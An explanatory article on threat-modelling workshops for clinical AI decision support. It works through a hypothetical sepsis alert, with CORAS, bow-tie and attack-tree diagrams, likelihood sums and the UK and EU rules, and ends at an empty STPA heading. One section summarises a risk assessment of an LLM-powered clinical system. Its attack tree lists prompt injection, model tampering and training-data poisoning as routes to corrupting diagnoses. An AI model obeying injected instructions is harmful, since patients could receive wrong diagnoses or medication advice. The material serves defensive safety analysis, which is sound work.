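# Threat modelling of clinical AI decision support in stakeholder workshops

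## What is a threat-modelling workshop, and why hold one for clinical AI?

A threat-modelling workshop is a meeting at which the people who build, use and depend on a system draw a diagram of how its use could lead to harm. For clinical AI, the system is software that advises a clinician, and the participants are usually clinicians, software developers and safety engineers, sometimes with patients. They leave with the diagram and a list of changes to make before the software reaches a ward. The National Health Service (NHS) in England usually calls such a meeting a "hazard workshop".

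### A sepsis alert and its vocabulary

A hypothetical tool warns hospital staff of possible sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs and which can kill quickly. Once an hour, the tool takes each patient's heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and latest blood results from the electronic record and computes a score between 0 and 100. If the score passes 70, the tool sends an alert to the handset of the nurse looking after the patient's bay. Staff make all the treatment decisions. The nurse may or may not go to the bed, and decides whether to call a doctor, who decides about antibiotics.

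That makes the tool an AI decision-support system, meaning software that uses a trained model to give a clinician a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation but leaves the decision to the clinician. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) contrast conventional decision support, which matches a patient's characteristics to an existing knowledge base, with AI systems, which apply a model trained on data from similar patients. In this tool, the model that turns readings into a score is the learned component, because its behaviour comes from data. The threshold of 70 and the routing of alerts to handsets are rules that somebody wrote and a reviewer can read. There is no such written rule for how many points a breathing rate of 24 should add for an 80-year-old, because the model learned this from data.

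Harm means injury or worse health for a patient, or another loss the group has agreed to prevent. The obvious harm here is organ failure because antibiotics came late. A less obvious one is an allergic reaction to antibiotics the patient never needed.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a patient is developing sepsis, her score is low, and no one intends to look at her before morning. Harm need not follow, because a nurse walking past may notice that she looks grey. A failure mode is a specific way in which a part, a person or an interaction fails to do what is needed. For example, the handset battery is flat, the laboratory files a result two hours late, or the nurse silences an alert that has already sounded four times. Another is that the model scores patients on beta-blockers too low because the drug holds their heart rate down.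 A threat model combines these in a structured account, here a diagram, of what could cause harm, how, and what could prevent it.

People in hospitals do not all use these words the same way. *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT*, by Habli, White and colleagues, describes three one-day workshops held in 2016 with 19 clinicians, 12 engineers, two researchers and one patient representative, followed by a review of the safety reports of 20 health IT systems. Clinicians were unfamiliar with the word "hazard" and talked of "risks" instead. Some hazards in the reports were technical faults, such as "network unavailability", with no mention of the patient. Others, such as "wrong prescription", were too general to show where in the hospital the problem arose. For the sepsis tool, "server down" would be too technical and "missed sepsis" too general. A useful entry states who fails to learn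 what, and at which point in the patient's care.

### Where the practice comes from

The term "threat modelling" comes from computer security. In 1999 two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, described six kinds of threat to a program: an attacker could pose as someone else, tamper with data, deny having done something, read secrets, make the service unavailable, or gain permissions they weren't given. Developers draw how data moves through a program and consider all six threats at each point. They can do this from a design, before the program is built.

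Chemical engineers had been holding similar meetings for decades. The British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. In this thorough but slow method, a team goes through a plant item by item and applies prompts called guide words, such as "more", "late" or "missing", to each part of the process. The British Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* describes a quicker, related method, the Structured What-If Checklist Technique, which also began in the chemical process industry. Its users ask "what if?" about the system as a whole, with a checklist as a reminder.

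Other dangerous industries adopted these methods, and two points in their guidance apply well to hospitals. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, wants both the operator and the workforce to know which hazards could lead to a major accident, and to recognise new hazards before they are introduced (*Hazard identification*, 2022). Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers brainstorming, HAZOP, checklists and structured what-if analysis, among other techniques. Airlines, airports and air-traffic services each manage the hazards within their own control, but they should also cooperate where their work meets. The sepsis tool has many such meeting points, because the manufacturer controls the model, the hospital's IT department controls the feed of blood results, and the ward controls who carries the handset.

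Health care adopted this approach late. National reviews urged it to adapt practices from aviation and similar sectors, as Habli, White and colleagues recount, and the NHS built its health IT safety process along those lines. For example, a safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers the content of shared care records rather than AI, lists safety issues that clinical informaticians and patient advisors identified in a hazard workshop on 31 May 2019.

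The word "threat", inherited from security, is awkward here because it suggests an enemy. Criminals could corrupt the record or take the alert service down, but most of the ways the sepsis tool could lead to patient harm don't require an attacker. For example, a tired nurse might type a temperature of 36.5 when the thermometer shows 39.5, a blood-pressure cuff of the wrong size might read high, or the hospital might change laboratory supplier and start receiving results in a different unit.

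It is practical to put accidents and sabotage on the same diagram because they can cause the same injury to the patient, and the same defence often works against both. For example, a check that rejects implausible lactate values will stop typing slips, errors from a broken analyser and some clumsy tampering. Most routes to injury are accidental, so a group that drew only attacks would miss them. Including attacks can help the group notice when it is relying entirely on a barrier that an intruder can switch off.

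The analogy fails in one respect because an attacker, unlike a mistyped temperature, looks for a way round a barrier. A group can use past records to estimate how often nurses mistype, but they are much less useful for predicting what a determined intruder will try next.

### Why accuracy does not settle safety

Suppose the manufacturer reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90 for the sepsis model. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients who have a condition above those who don't, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUC of 0.90 suggests that the model ranks patients well, but it doesn't show how many alerts the nurse will get or how many of them will be right.

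Alattal and colleagues provide figures for trying this out. They report on an expert group, convened by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), that looked at models for predicting heart attacks in 10,000 synthetic patients. The simplest model, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.90. It flagged 78% of the patients who had a heart attack (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 85% of those who had none (its specificity). Its precision was 0.46, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

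Together these numbers imply that roughly one synthetic patient in seven had a heart attack. Sepsis on a general ward would be rarer than that. Carry the same sensitivity and specificity over to 1,000 ward patients, of whom, say, 20 develop sepsis:

- true alerts: 0.78 × 20 ≈ 16
- missed patients: 20 − 16 = 4
- false alerts: 0.15 × 980 = 147

About one alert in ten is now right, although the model is no worse at distinguishing patients who need an alert from those who don't. How a nurse responds to the alerts depends on conditions on the ward, which don't change the manufacturer's accuracy figures. She may check every alert during the day, when she has six patients and a doctor nearby, but learn to silence them at night, when she has twenty patients.

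Even a correct alert may not change a patient's care. In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) imagine a company selling a hospital an AI tool for recognising deteriorating patients, similar to the sepsis alert. They point out that existing systems without AI already identify many such patients, but treatment is not always escalated as a result. If the reason is that no doctor can come, a better detector will not help.

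The opinion article's nearest thing to a measured case comes from ambulance control rooms, where call handlers miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital. AI systems built to catch these arrests may score well on past recordings, but they have not been shown to improve overall performance of the task in real settings. One example from an opinion article does not prove that accurate tools generally fail to help, but it is enough to show that accuracy does not guarantee benefit.

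A model's overall performance figure can also hide poor performance for some patients. Habli, Sujan and Lawton mention patients with several illnesses and groups who are scarce in the training data. They add that performance can drift as the patient population changes or as the tool moves to another site. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It is much less clear whether workshop participants can foresee such failures than whether they can foresee a flat battery.

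The clinician is supposed to catch the error. She has information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looks, but it helps only if she uses it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, when other evidence should outweigh it. With the sepsis tool, the absence of an alarm is more worrying than an alarm, because a nurse who feels vaguely uneasy about a patient may see a score of 31 and move on. In a pilot study that the MHRA's group evaluated, clinicians diagnosed more accurately overall when the software explained its individual predictions, but they also tended to over-rely on its suggestions.

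NHS guidance leaves the final decision to a human, so manufacturers often add a clinician as the last step. Habli, Sujan and Lawton point out that this clinician must either check everything, which repeats much of the work the software was meant to save, or rely on trust built up over time. They concede that the problem is less severe for a tool that only triggers a review, such as the sepsis alert as described. It would become more severe if the next version named a diagnosis or recommended a drug.

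Harm depends on who sees the output, when they see it, and what they do next. No single participant knows all of that. The developer knows what the model was trained on, but may need a night nurse to explain how staff respond to repeated alerts. This is the main reason to hold a workshop, whether or not a regulator asks for one.

### What the rules require

The rules that apply to clinical AI decision support require manufacturers, and in some cases hospitals, to identify hazards or risks systematically, deal with them and keep a record, but none of the rules requires a workshop or a diagram.

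Risk management of medical devices is based on ISO 14971, an international standard whose third edition dates from 2019. It requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, evaluate and control the risks, and keep doing so throughout the product's life. Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England, notes in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the risk-management team must include an appropriate clinical professional. This is the closest the standard comes to requiring a workshop, and the team could still do its work by email.

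Guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning now exists in two generations. The first is *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), a 33-page guide from the American Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). The British Standards Institution (BSI) published it jointly as BS/AAMI 34971. According to the trade publication MedTech Intelligence, the guide grew out of a 2022 report that the US Food and Drug Administration recognised. A standards catalogue still lists the American guide as active.

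A fuller international document, ISO/TS 24971-2, joined it in June 2026. NSF, a certification and consulting body, explains in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) that the new document builds on the older guide and adds no requirements to ISO 14971. NSF considers the most useful part to be a 15-row table that links hazards to sequences of events, harms and possible controls, and includes bias, overfitting and overtrust. A workshop could take its prompts from this table. The document also has a catalogue of questions, which its writers explicitly decline to call a checklist. NSF complains that the document names problems such as the threshold for detecting drift without showing how to set one. Devices that use large language models or generative AI are excluded, as BSI confirms on the page for its own edition, so the document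 would cover the sepsis score but not a chatbot that summarises the patient's notes.

England has two further standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Each requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior registered clinician, and a hazard log, which is a maintained record of hazards, their causes, their controls and the evidence that the controls work. The manufacturer must also give the hospital its safety case report, but it need not share its ISO 14971 file. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says that the officer's activities "may include" workshops, and it lists fishbone diagrams as one of several methods that an organisation can choose.

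According to Shahidipour, these standards cover medical-device software that is part of a health IT system, but not standalone device software, even when the NHS uses it. The sepsis tool draws on the electronic record and sends alerts through the hospital's own system, so the standards would almost certainly apply to it. They might not apply if the same model ran in a separate app and a nurse typed in the readings.

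DCB0129 and DCB0160, which NHS pages often call "mandatory", have less legal force than that word suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards, in force from July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026, but NHS England expects to use those powers only for future revisions. The review acknowledges that the current standards do not deal adequately with AI, and all 11 of its focus groups identified gaps, including in AI governance. The public consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

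A wider British reform is also under way. The MHRA has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in health care, though this does not immediately change the law, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

In the European Union, Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk-management system throughout the product's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures to address them, and test the system. This duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the dates and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

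The date for medical devices is now 2 August 2028, the later of two. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the Annex III group as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Medical devices belong to Annex I, though Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* adds the condition that the device must need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The sepsis tool very probably would need this assessment, since EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment into a class that requires it. However, Annex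 III lists emergency patient triage, so the earlier date might apply to a version sold to sort arrivals in an emergency department.

It is not yet clear how much Article 9 will add for device makers. The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing device rules protect patients well enough to limit the Act's requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing also points to a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the primary framework. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards meant to support the high-risk rules had appeared, and it covers quality management.

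Most of these duties fall on manufacturers, who cannot observe the wards where their systems are used. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, therefore expects a health-care organisation to make its own assessment of how an AI system could create risk in combination with its existing systems, procedures and staff. DCB0160 has the same purpose in England. Habli, White and colleagues found that hospitals commonly started from the manufacturer's hazard log, and that many adopted it without making the changes needed for local conditions. One participant described last-minute work, left to whichever clinician had the job, with generic hazards "often lifted from other documents". Such a log can satisfy an auditor but still omit local hazards, such as a part of the ward where handsets lose their signal.

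## How does a diagram trace a cause to patient harm?

A threat diagram traces a cause to patient harm by putting each step between them in its own box and joining the boxes with arrows in the order the steps would happen. Anyone in the workshop can then point to an arrow and ask whether one step leads to the next, and how often. CORAS diagrams, bow-ties and attack trees all describe routes to a loss, but they emphasise different parts of the route, so the choice of notation affects what a group is likely to discuss.

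### The parts of a CORAS diagram

CORAS is a risk analysis method with its own diagram language. A European research project began developing it for computer security in 2001. *The CORAS approach for model-based risk management applied to a telemedicine service* (Stamatiou, Skipenes and colleagues, 2003) describes an early trial in health care, on a system that let doctors work with patients remotely.

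den Braber, Hogganvik and colleagues (2007), in *Model-based security analysis in seven steps*, explain the language through a made-up case based on real ones. A general practitioner (GP) at a health centre examines a patient's heart while a cardiologist at the regional hospital follows the data over a network. One route in their diagram starts with the GP, who types wrong information into the health record. The software does not check what she types, so the record is now wrong, the patient may get a wrong diagnosis, and her health may suffer.

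Every CORAS threat diagram has the same kinds of parts. The table applies them to the sepsis tool, for a patient whose lactate result arrives late. Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises in severe sepsis. The definitions follow *Dynamic Cyber Risk Assessment for Connected Medical Devices* (Erdogan, Carmichael and colleagues, 2024), except that of treatment, which comes from den Braber and colleagues.

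| Part | Meaning | Question for the group | Sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A potential cause of an unwanted incident | Who or what could start this? | The laboratory computer, which files results late |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that lets the threat cause harm | What makes this possible? | The tool computes a score without lactate and does not mention the gap |
| Threat scenario | A chain of events that a threat starts | What happens next, and in what order? | A septic patient scores 31, and no alert goes out |
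| Unwanted incident | An event that harms an asset | At what point do we lose something? | Antibiotics start late |
| Asset | Something that a party values and wants to protect | What are we protecting, and for whom? | The patient's health |
| Treatment | A change that makes an incident rarer or less serious | What could we change, and where? | A missing-data warning on the handset |

The finished diagram reads from left to right, with threats on the left and assets on the right, but the discussion often runs the other way. In den Braber and colleagues' example, the workshop leader first asks what people are most worried about, which a nurse can answer without knowing anything about the software. The leader then asks who or what might start it, and what makes it possible.

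CORAS has three symbols for threats: one for a person who means harm, one for a person who makes a mistake, and one for anything that is not a person. For the sepsis tool, these threats could be an intruder who alters blood results, a nurse who mistypes a temperature, and the laboratory computer. Den Braber and colleagues recommend a separate diagram for each kind of threat because this makes it easier to conclude, for example, that most of the serious risks come from human error. However, one remedy, such as the check for implausible lactate values, may belong in several diagrams, and a group looking at one diagram at a time may underrate it.

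The learned component fits this scheme awkwardly. Suppose the training data contained no patients on dialysis, and the model scores them too low when they develop sepsis. Nobody on the ward has made a mistake, and the cause is neither malware nor a failure, which are Erdogan and colleagues' examples of non-human threats. In this notation, a group could still draw the model as the threat and the gap in the training data as the vulnerability, provided somebody in the room knows or suspects that the gap exists.

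Groups looking for treatments focus mostly on vulnerabilities. In den Braber and colleagues' example, the leader knows this from experience and reminds participants that they can also act on the threat or on a later scenario. For the late lactate result, the laboratory could file results faster, the tool could display a warning, or the ward could check every patient whose result is outstanding. In the telemedicine example, the group chose one or two extra days of training for GPs and a shorter list of people with maintenance access. Neither treatment adds the missing check on what the GP types, but the diagram still shows "no input validation", so a later reader can see that the weakness is open and ask why.

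A diagram that began as a security exercise can leave patients at its edge. den Braber and colleagues' analysts class the patient's health as an "indirect" asset because it suffers only after harm to a record or to the service, even though their client ranks it as the most important asset. Erdogan and colleagues diagram threats to a wearable patch that monitors hydration. Their diagram has five threat scenarios, and one route runs in some detail from an insider, through a compromised test computer, to altered sensor data. It then goes from the integrity of the data to the patient's health in a single step, without showing a clinician who reads the data and makes a decision. A diagram of a decision-support system needs to use most of its boxes for that last step.

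An example from the oil industry is closer to the sepsis alert. In *Security risk analysis of system changes exemplified within the oil and gas domain*, Refsdal, Solhaug and Stølen analyse a software agent that advises managers on whether to permit risky jobs, such as welding, on an oil rig. The agent sends either a warning or an empty message, and the managers make the final decision. The threats that come with the agent are a hacker, an overworked maintainer and an unreliable communication link. No box represents an agent that works as designed and sends an empty message about a dangerous job, and none represents a manager who takes the empty message as approval. CORAS has symbols for both, so the omission came from the analysis rather than the notation.

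A group can test a diagram by reading it aloud as sentences, so that a nurse who finds the symbols confusing can still object to what it claims. Slides from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where den Braber and colleagues worked, give rules for turning any CORAS diagram into English sentences. In their example, a computer virus exploits out-of-date protection to infect a server, and the infection leads to the server going down with a conditional likelihood of 0.2. In the sepsis case, the sentences would say that a late result exploits the tool's lack of a missing-data warning to produce a low score in a septic patient, which leads to late antibiotics.

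### How likelihoods combine

After drawing the boxes, the group can attach numbers to them. Refsdal and colleagues calculate that if a scenario occurs with frequency *f*, and each occurrence leads along an arrow to the next event with probability *p*, the scenario contributes *f* × *p* occurrences of that event. For example, if there are five late results a month and 40% of them end with no alert, they contribute 5 × 0.4 = 2 missed alerts a month.

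Refsdal and colleagues call *p* a conditional ratio because it can exceed 1 when one event causes several others. In the telemedicine diagram, for example, participants expected the system to become slow about once a year, but expected this slowness to prevent doctors from reaching a diagnosis two to five times a year. Both estimates can be right if one slowdown affects several patients.

According to Stølen's slides *Security Risk Assessment III* (2020), the product *f* × *p* gives the full frequency of an incident only if the incident has no other cause; otherwise, it gives a minimum. The slides also state that contributions from two routes can be added only if no single occurrence counts under both. If the routes overlap, the combined frequency lies between the larger contribution and the sum of the two.

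Most groups have to estimate these numbers. According to the CORAS project's website, reliable data are often unavailable, so participants rely on experience, even for incidents that may never have happened. The telemedicine group used verbal ratings with ranges behind them, such as "unlikely" for two to five times in ten years. Health records could be exposed if someone sent them to the wrong people, rated "rare" (at most once in ten years), or kept copies on a local computer, rated "unlikely". The analysts added the two ranges and proposed "unlikely" for the exposure itself, but the participants chose "rare". They may well have been right, because adding the ranges assumes that every stored copy leads to a breach (*p* = 1).

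Even rough estimates can expose a contradiction. Refsdal and colleagues suppose that a group expects hackers to get into the advice agent 3 to 5 times in ten years, with an 80–100% chance of causing a malfunction each time. The group also expects 20 to 50 mistakes by maintainers, with a 20–40% chance each time. Hacking would then cause 2.4 to 5 malfunctions and maintainers' mistakes 4 to 20, for a total of 6.4 to 25. The group's direct estimate of the total is 5 to 20, which is close enough. If it had been 1 to 2, at least one of the estimates would have been wrong, and the group would have had to find out which.

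### The sepsis alert, with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Each month, 5 patients with sepsis have a late lactate result, and 40% of them get no alert, which makes 2 missed alerts. Another 4 patients with sepsis are on dialysis, a group absent from the training data. Half of them get no alert, which makes 2 more. No patient belongs to both groups, so the two routes add up to 4 missed alerts a month.

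A missed alert doesn't always delay treatment, because a nurse may notice that the patient is ill. Before the hospital had the tool, nurses caught 70% of such patients. If they still do, 30% of the 4 patients missed each month, or 1.2, are treated late. But nurses can now see the tool's score, and a low one may reassure them. If they catch only 50%, the number treated late rises to 2.0 a month.

The manufacturer then offers a missing-data warning that cuts the miss rate among patients with late results from 40% to 20%. That route now contributes 1 missed alert instead of 2, so the total falls to 3, and 1.5 patients a month get late treatment.

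| Situation | Missed alerts | Nurses catch | Delayed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses check as they did before | 2 + 2 = 4 | 70% | 1.2 |
| A low score reassures them | 2 + 2 = 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Reassurance, with the warning | 1 + 2 = 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| No reassurance, with the warning | 1 + 2 = 3 | 70% | 0.9 |

Without a diagram, somebody doing these sums would probably take the 70% from an audit done before the tool arrived and get 1.2. On a diagram, the low score has one arrow leading to "no alert" and needs another leading to the nurse's own check, because she sees the score too. Drawing the second arrow gives the group a reason to ask whether 70% still holds.

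The diagram also shows where each remedy takes effect. The two routes meet at the nurse's check, so a change there helps both groups of patients. Restoring her vigilance to 70% would leave 1.2 delayed treatments, compared with 1.5 with the warning. The warning acts on only one route, because the dialysis patients' data are complete and do not trigger it. Dialysis patients account for half of the delayed treatments before the warning is added and two-thirds afterwards. A manufacturer that reported only the fall from 2.0 to 1.5 could truthfully claim a 25% improvement, although dialysis patients would not have benefited.

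If some dialysis patients also had late results, the group might have counted them twice. Stølen's rule would then put the number of missed alerts between 2 and 4, and the number of delayed treatments, with reassurance, between 1.0 and 2.0.

The group may also disagree about how strongly a low score reassures people. Suppose it can only estimate that nurses will catch 40–60% of the patients. Delayed treatments range from 1.6 to 2.4 without the warning and from 1.2 to 1.8 with it. The ranges overlap, but the warning removes a quarter of the delays at any catch rate, provided it doesn't change how nurses behave with other patients. The group can therefore agree that the warning helps without agreeing on the catch rate. It would need better estimates to choose between the warning and a measure to keep nurses alert.

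CORAS diagrams do not show the tool's benefits. Refsdal and colleagues acknowledge that the method protects things of value that already exist and does not weigh risks against gains. Without the tool, if nurses caught 70% of the 9 patients, 2.7 would be treated late. With the tool and the reassurance it gives, 2.0 would be treated late, assuming that every alert leads to prompt treatment. The tool therefore does more good than harm overall. The benefit is much smaller for patients on dialysis, with 1.2 treated late without the tool and 1.0 with it. If the model missed more than 60% of these patients instead of 50%, they would be better off without the tool.

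Refsdal and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a version of the diagram that marks whether each box exists before a change, after it, or both. A group could use it to compare the ward with and without the tool, but someone would have to think to draw the routes to harm that the tool removes as well as those it creates.

Erdogan and colleagues want to keep such estimates up to date after the workshop. They attach yes-or-no questions, called indicators, to parts of the diagram, and software recalculates the likelihoods when an answer changes. For the sepsis tool, an indicator might be whether more than 5% of lactate results arrived late this week. They had not yet validated the approach in case studies when they wrote the paper.

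The calculation is possible because CORAS diagrams contain no loops, so software can convert them into a Bayesian network, a chart of linked probabilities. Events on a ward do form loops, however. Nurses learn from false alerts to silence the handset, a manager responds by raising the threshold, and the system then misses more patients, so someone lowers the threshold again. A CORAS diagram can show only one pass through this cycle.

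### Bow-ties and the nurse as a barrier

The CORAS notation in den Braber and colleagues' guide has symbols for weaknesses and proposed treatments, but none for a defence that already works. A CORAS diagram of the sepsis tool therefore shows the nurse's check, which saves 70% of the patients, only as a number on an arrow, so her role is hard to see.

A bow-tie diagram gives such defences their own boxes. One unwanted event, called the top event, is in the middle. Lines connect it to its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right, and barriers sit on these lines. According to guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the bow-tie combines an older diagram of causes and consequences with the idea of barriers against accidents. It became fairly popular in oil and gas, mining and aviation between the 1990s and the 2010s.

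Bow-tie diagrams use the word "hazard" differently from hazard logs, which may at first confuse people who are used to the logs. In an example from Public Health Wales' *Bow tie safety model toolkit*, the hazard is giving insulin, an ordinary and necessary activity that carries a danger. The top event is hypoglycaemia, when the patient's blood sugar falls too low. A hazard log would more likely list something between the two, such as a patient receiving too much insulin.

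The sepsis tool can appear as a barrier on a bow-tie diagram with "sepsis goes unrecognised" in the middle. A patient who develops an infection is on the left, and the tool's alert and the nurse's own check are barriers between the infection and the middle. Organ failure and death are on the right, with later barriers before them, such as the doctor's round or a relative who insists that something is wrong.

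Late lactate results then become what the Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis* (2024), an NHS guide, calls a degradation factor, something that weakens a barrier without necessarily defeating it. The missing-data warning is a "safeguard", which protects the barrier and not the patient directly. The guide describes distinguishing true barriers from safeguards as an important result of the analysis. A hospital that counted the alert and its missing-data warning as two barriers would overestimate its protection.

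The guide lists six tests for a barrier, taken from the patient-safety researchers McLeod and Bowie. Somebody must be responsible for the barrier, and it must be traceable to the local management system. It must be specific to the threat or consequence in question and independent of the other barriers on the same line. It should be able to prevent the event if every other barrier failed, and it must be auditable.

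The nurse's check is a weak barrier. Probably no one is formally responsible for ensuring that she notices patients the tool has missed, and an auditor would struggle to measure whether she does. On its own, the check stops at most 70% of cases, but McLeod and Bowie accept that barriers in health care are seldom absolute, so this need not disqualify it. Its dependence on the score is a more serious problem. If the nurse looks at the score before she looks at the patient, the error that silences the alert also weakens her check, so the two barriers fail together. In the invented example, this dependence raises the number of delayed treatments from 1.2 to 2.0.

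This affects which remedies are worth adopting. The guide advises a group to find out why an existing barrier failed before adding another, since the new one may fail for the same reason. A second nurse who reviews the same low scores would be such a barrier. A bedside check at fixed times, before anyone opens the score, would be more independent but would take more of the nurse's time on the night shift.

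A bow-tie leaves out some of what a CORAS diagram shows. It usually has one top event, so a group that also worries about needless antibiotics or the theft of records needs further diagrams. It also compresses the events between a cause and the top event. In the sepsis example, the missing result, the gap in the calculation and the score of 31 are all reduced to a degradation factor attached to the alert. A developer who has to fix the software would find the CORAS version more useful, while a ward manager who wants to know what currently protects patients may prefer the bow-tie.

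### AND, OR and attack trees

Some bow-tie diagrams use logic gates to show how causes combine. In *A Risk Assessment Framework Proposal Based on Bow-Tie Analysis for Medical Image Diagnosis Sharing within Telemedicine*, the left half of the bow-tie is a fault tree, which works back from an unwanted event through its causes. The causes are joined by AND gates, where all of them must occur, or OR gates, where any one is enough.

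If two independent causes have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the event above them has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 under an AND gate. Under an OR gate, the probability is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44, about seven times as high.

An attack tree applies the same logic to an attacker. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below are ways to achieve it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling (2013)*, a survey of such notations, traces them to the threat logic trees that Weiss introduced in 1991, and infers from their resemblance to fault trees that they grew out of safety engineering. Jakšić, Herzner and Siddhartha (2020), in *Security Risk Assessment with Attack Trees*, include a third gate, a sequential AND, for steps that an attacker must take in order.

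For the sepsis tool, the attacker's goal at the top might be to stop alerts on one ward. An OR gate could join three routes: corrupting the readings, changing the threshold, or disabling the message service. The second route might need an AND gate, because the attacker must both gain access to the settings and keep anyone from noticing the change. Defenders can close that route by preventing either step under the AND gate, but they have to close all three routes under the OR gate to stop the attacker from reaching the goal.

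The probability formulas assume that causes occur independently. They are less reliable for attacks than for faults, because an attacker looks for a way round each barrier and so does not choose routes independently.

Attack trees leave out more of the clinical setting than the other notations do. They don't include a tired nurse or a late laboratory result, because the survey limits its subject to malicious actions. The tree also stops when the attacker succeeds. Whether a patient is harmed after the alerts stop depends on the ward, and a group would need a CORAS diagram or the right half of a bow-tie diagram to show that.

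### An attack tree for a system with a language model

Attack-focused studies of clinical decision support have begun to appear. In *Safeguarding Healthcare*, Hamel, Zarcu and colleagues (2023) used diagrams of data flow and message sequences to find uses of such a system that might lead to a breach of security or privacy. They sorted the threats using STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat, and a set of prompt cards.

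Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, also begin with STRIDE, but argue that the threats it produces are too vague to rate. For example, "someone alters an input" could be trivial or fatal. They therefore place each threat in an attack tree, which shows what must be true before the threat can happen and what it would achieve.

The system in the paper is a representative design, not a product in use. A user types a question into a web application, and a software agent plans the work, fetches health records, consults outside services and passes instructions to a large language model, which writes the answer. The trees cover three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and making the system unavailable. For lack of space, the paper works out only the interference goal in detail.

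Five branches lead to that goal. An attacker could insert instructions into the text the model reads, exploit poorly separated user sessions, disrupt the agent that coordinates the work, tamper with the model, or intercept web traffic. Most of the conditions below these branches sit under OR gates. Corrupting the model through its training data sits under an AND gate because it requires all three of access to those data, a system that is still retraining, and weak filtering.

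Nagaraja and Bahsi then score four risks. They rate likelihood from 1 to 5, according to how much clinical or procedural knowledge and technical skill an attack needs, and impact from 1 (no clinical harm) to 5 (life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system). They multiply the two:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
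| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Unlike the products in the sepsis example, which counted missed alerts, these scores only rank the risks. A risk rated 4 for likelihood is not twice as likely as one rated 2. Changing one judgement can also change the ranking. If a wrong diagnosis were rated 3 for likelihood instead of 4, its score would be 15, and corrupted medication advice would move to the top.

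Each likelihood is based only on the most plausible route, which is usually inserting instructions into the model's input. In Stølen's terms, this takes the lower end of the possible range, as if the other routes added nothing. This is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but a hospital could fix the easiest route and wrongly assume the risk is gone. Nagaraja and Bahsi warn that another route might then become the main one.

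The two researchers, who work in university departments of computing and security, made the judgements themselves, drawing on published work and known deployments. The impact score of 5 for a wrong diagnosis is therefore their estimate of what would happen on a ward. The scoring does not account for whether a doctor would doubt the diagnosis or be too busy to question it. The researchers planned to ask health professionals and security practitioners to check the results, but had not yet done so.

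## How do diagrams of control and daily work reveal unsafe interactions?

Diagrams of control show who directs whom and what information comes back, and diagrams of daily work show how one person's activity affects another's. A group can use either kind to find combinations that are unsafe even though every part does what its designers intended.

*System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes, for example, a "weight update" rule in the health record of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The rule replaces the weight used to calculate drug doses with the patient's latest measured weight. Hospital wards value it because doctors often neglect to enter a dosing weight and VA nurses are not allowed to. Cancer specialists, however, want the weight to stay fixed throughout a course of chemotherapy. If a cancer patient is weighed at a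 primary care visit, the scales, the rule and the clinic can all work as intended, but the dosing weight changes, the chemotherapy plan becomes inaccurate, and somebody has to review it again by hand.

A CORAS diagram could show this route once someone had identified it, but a group looking for threats and vulnerabilities has little reason to suspect a rule that works. STPA and FRAM start from the interactions instead.

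### The four steps of STPA

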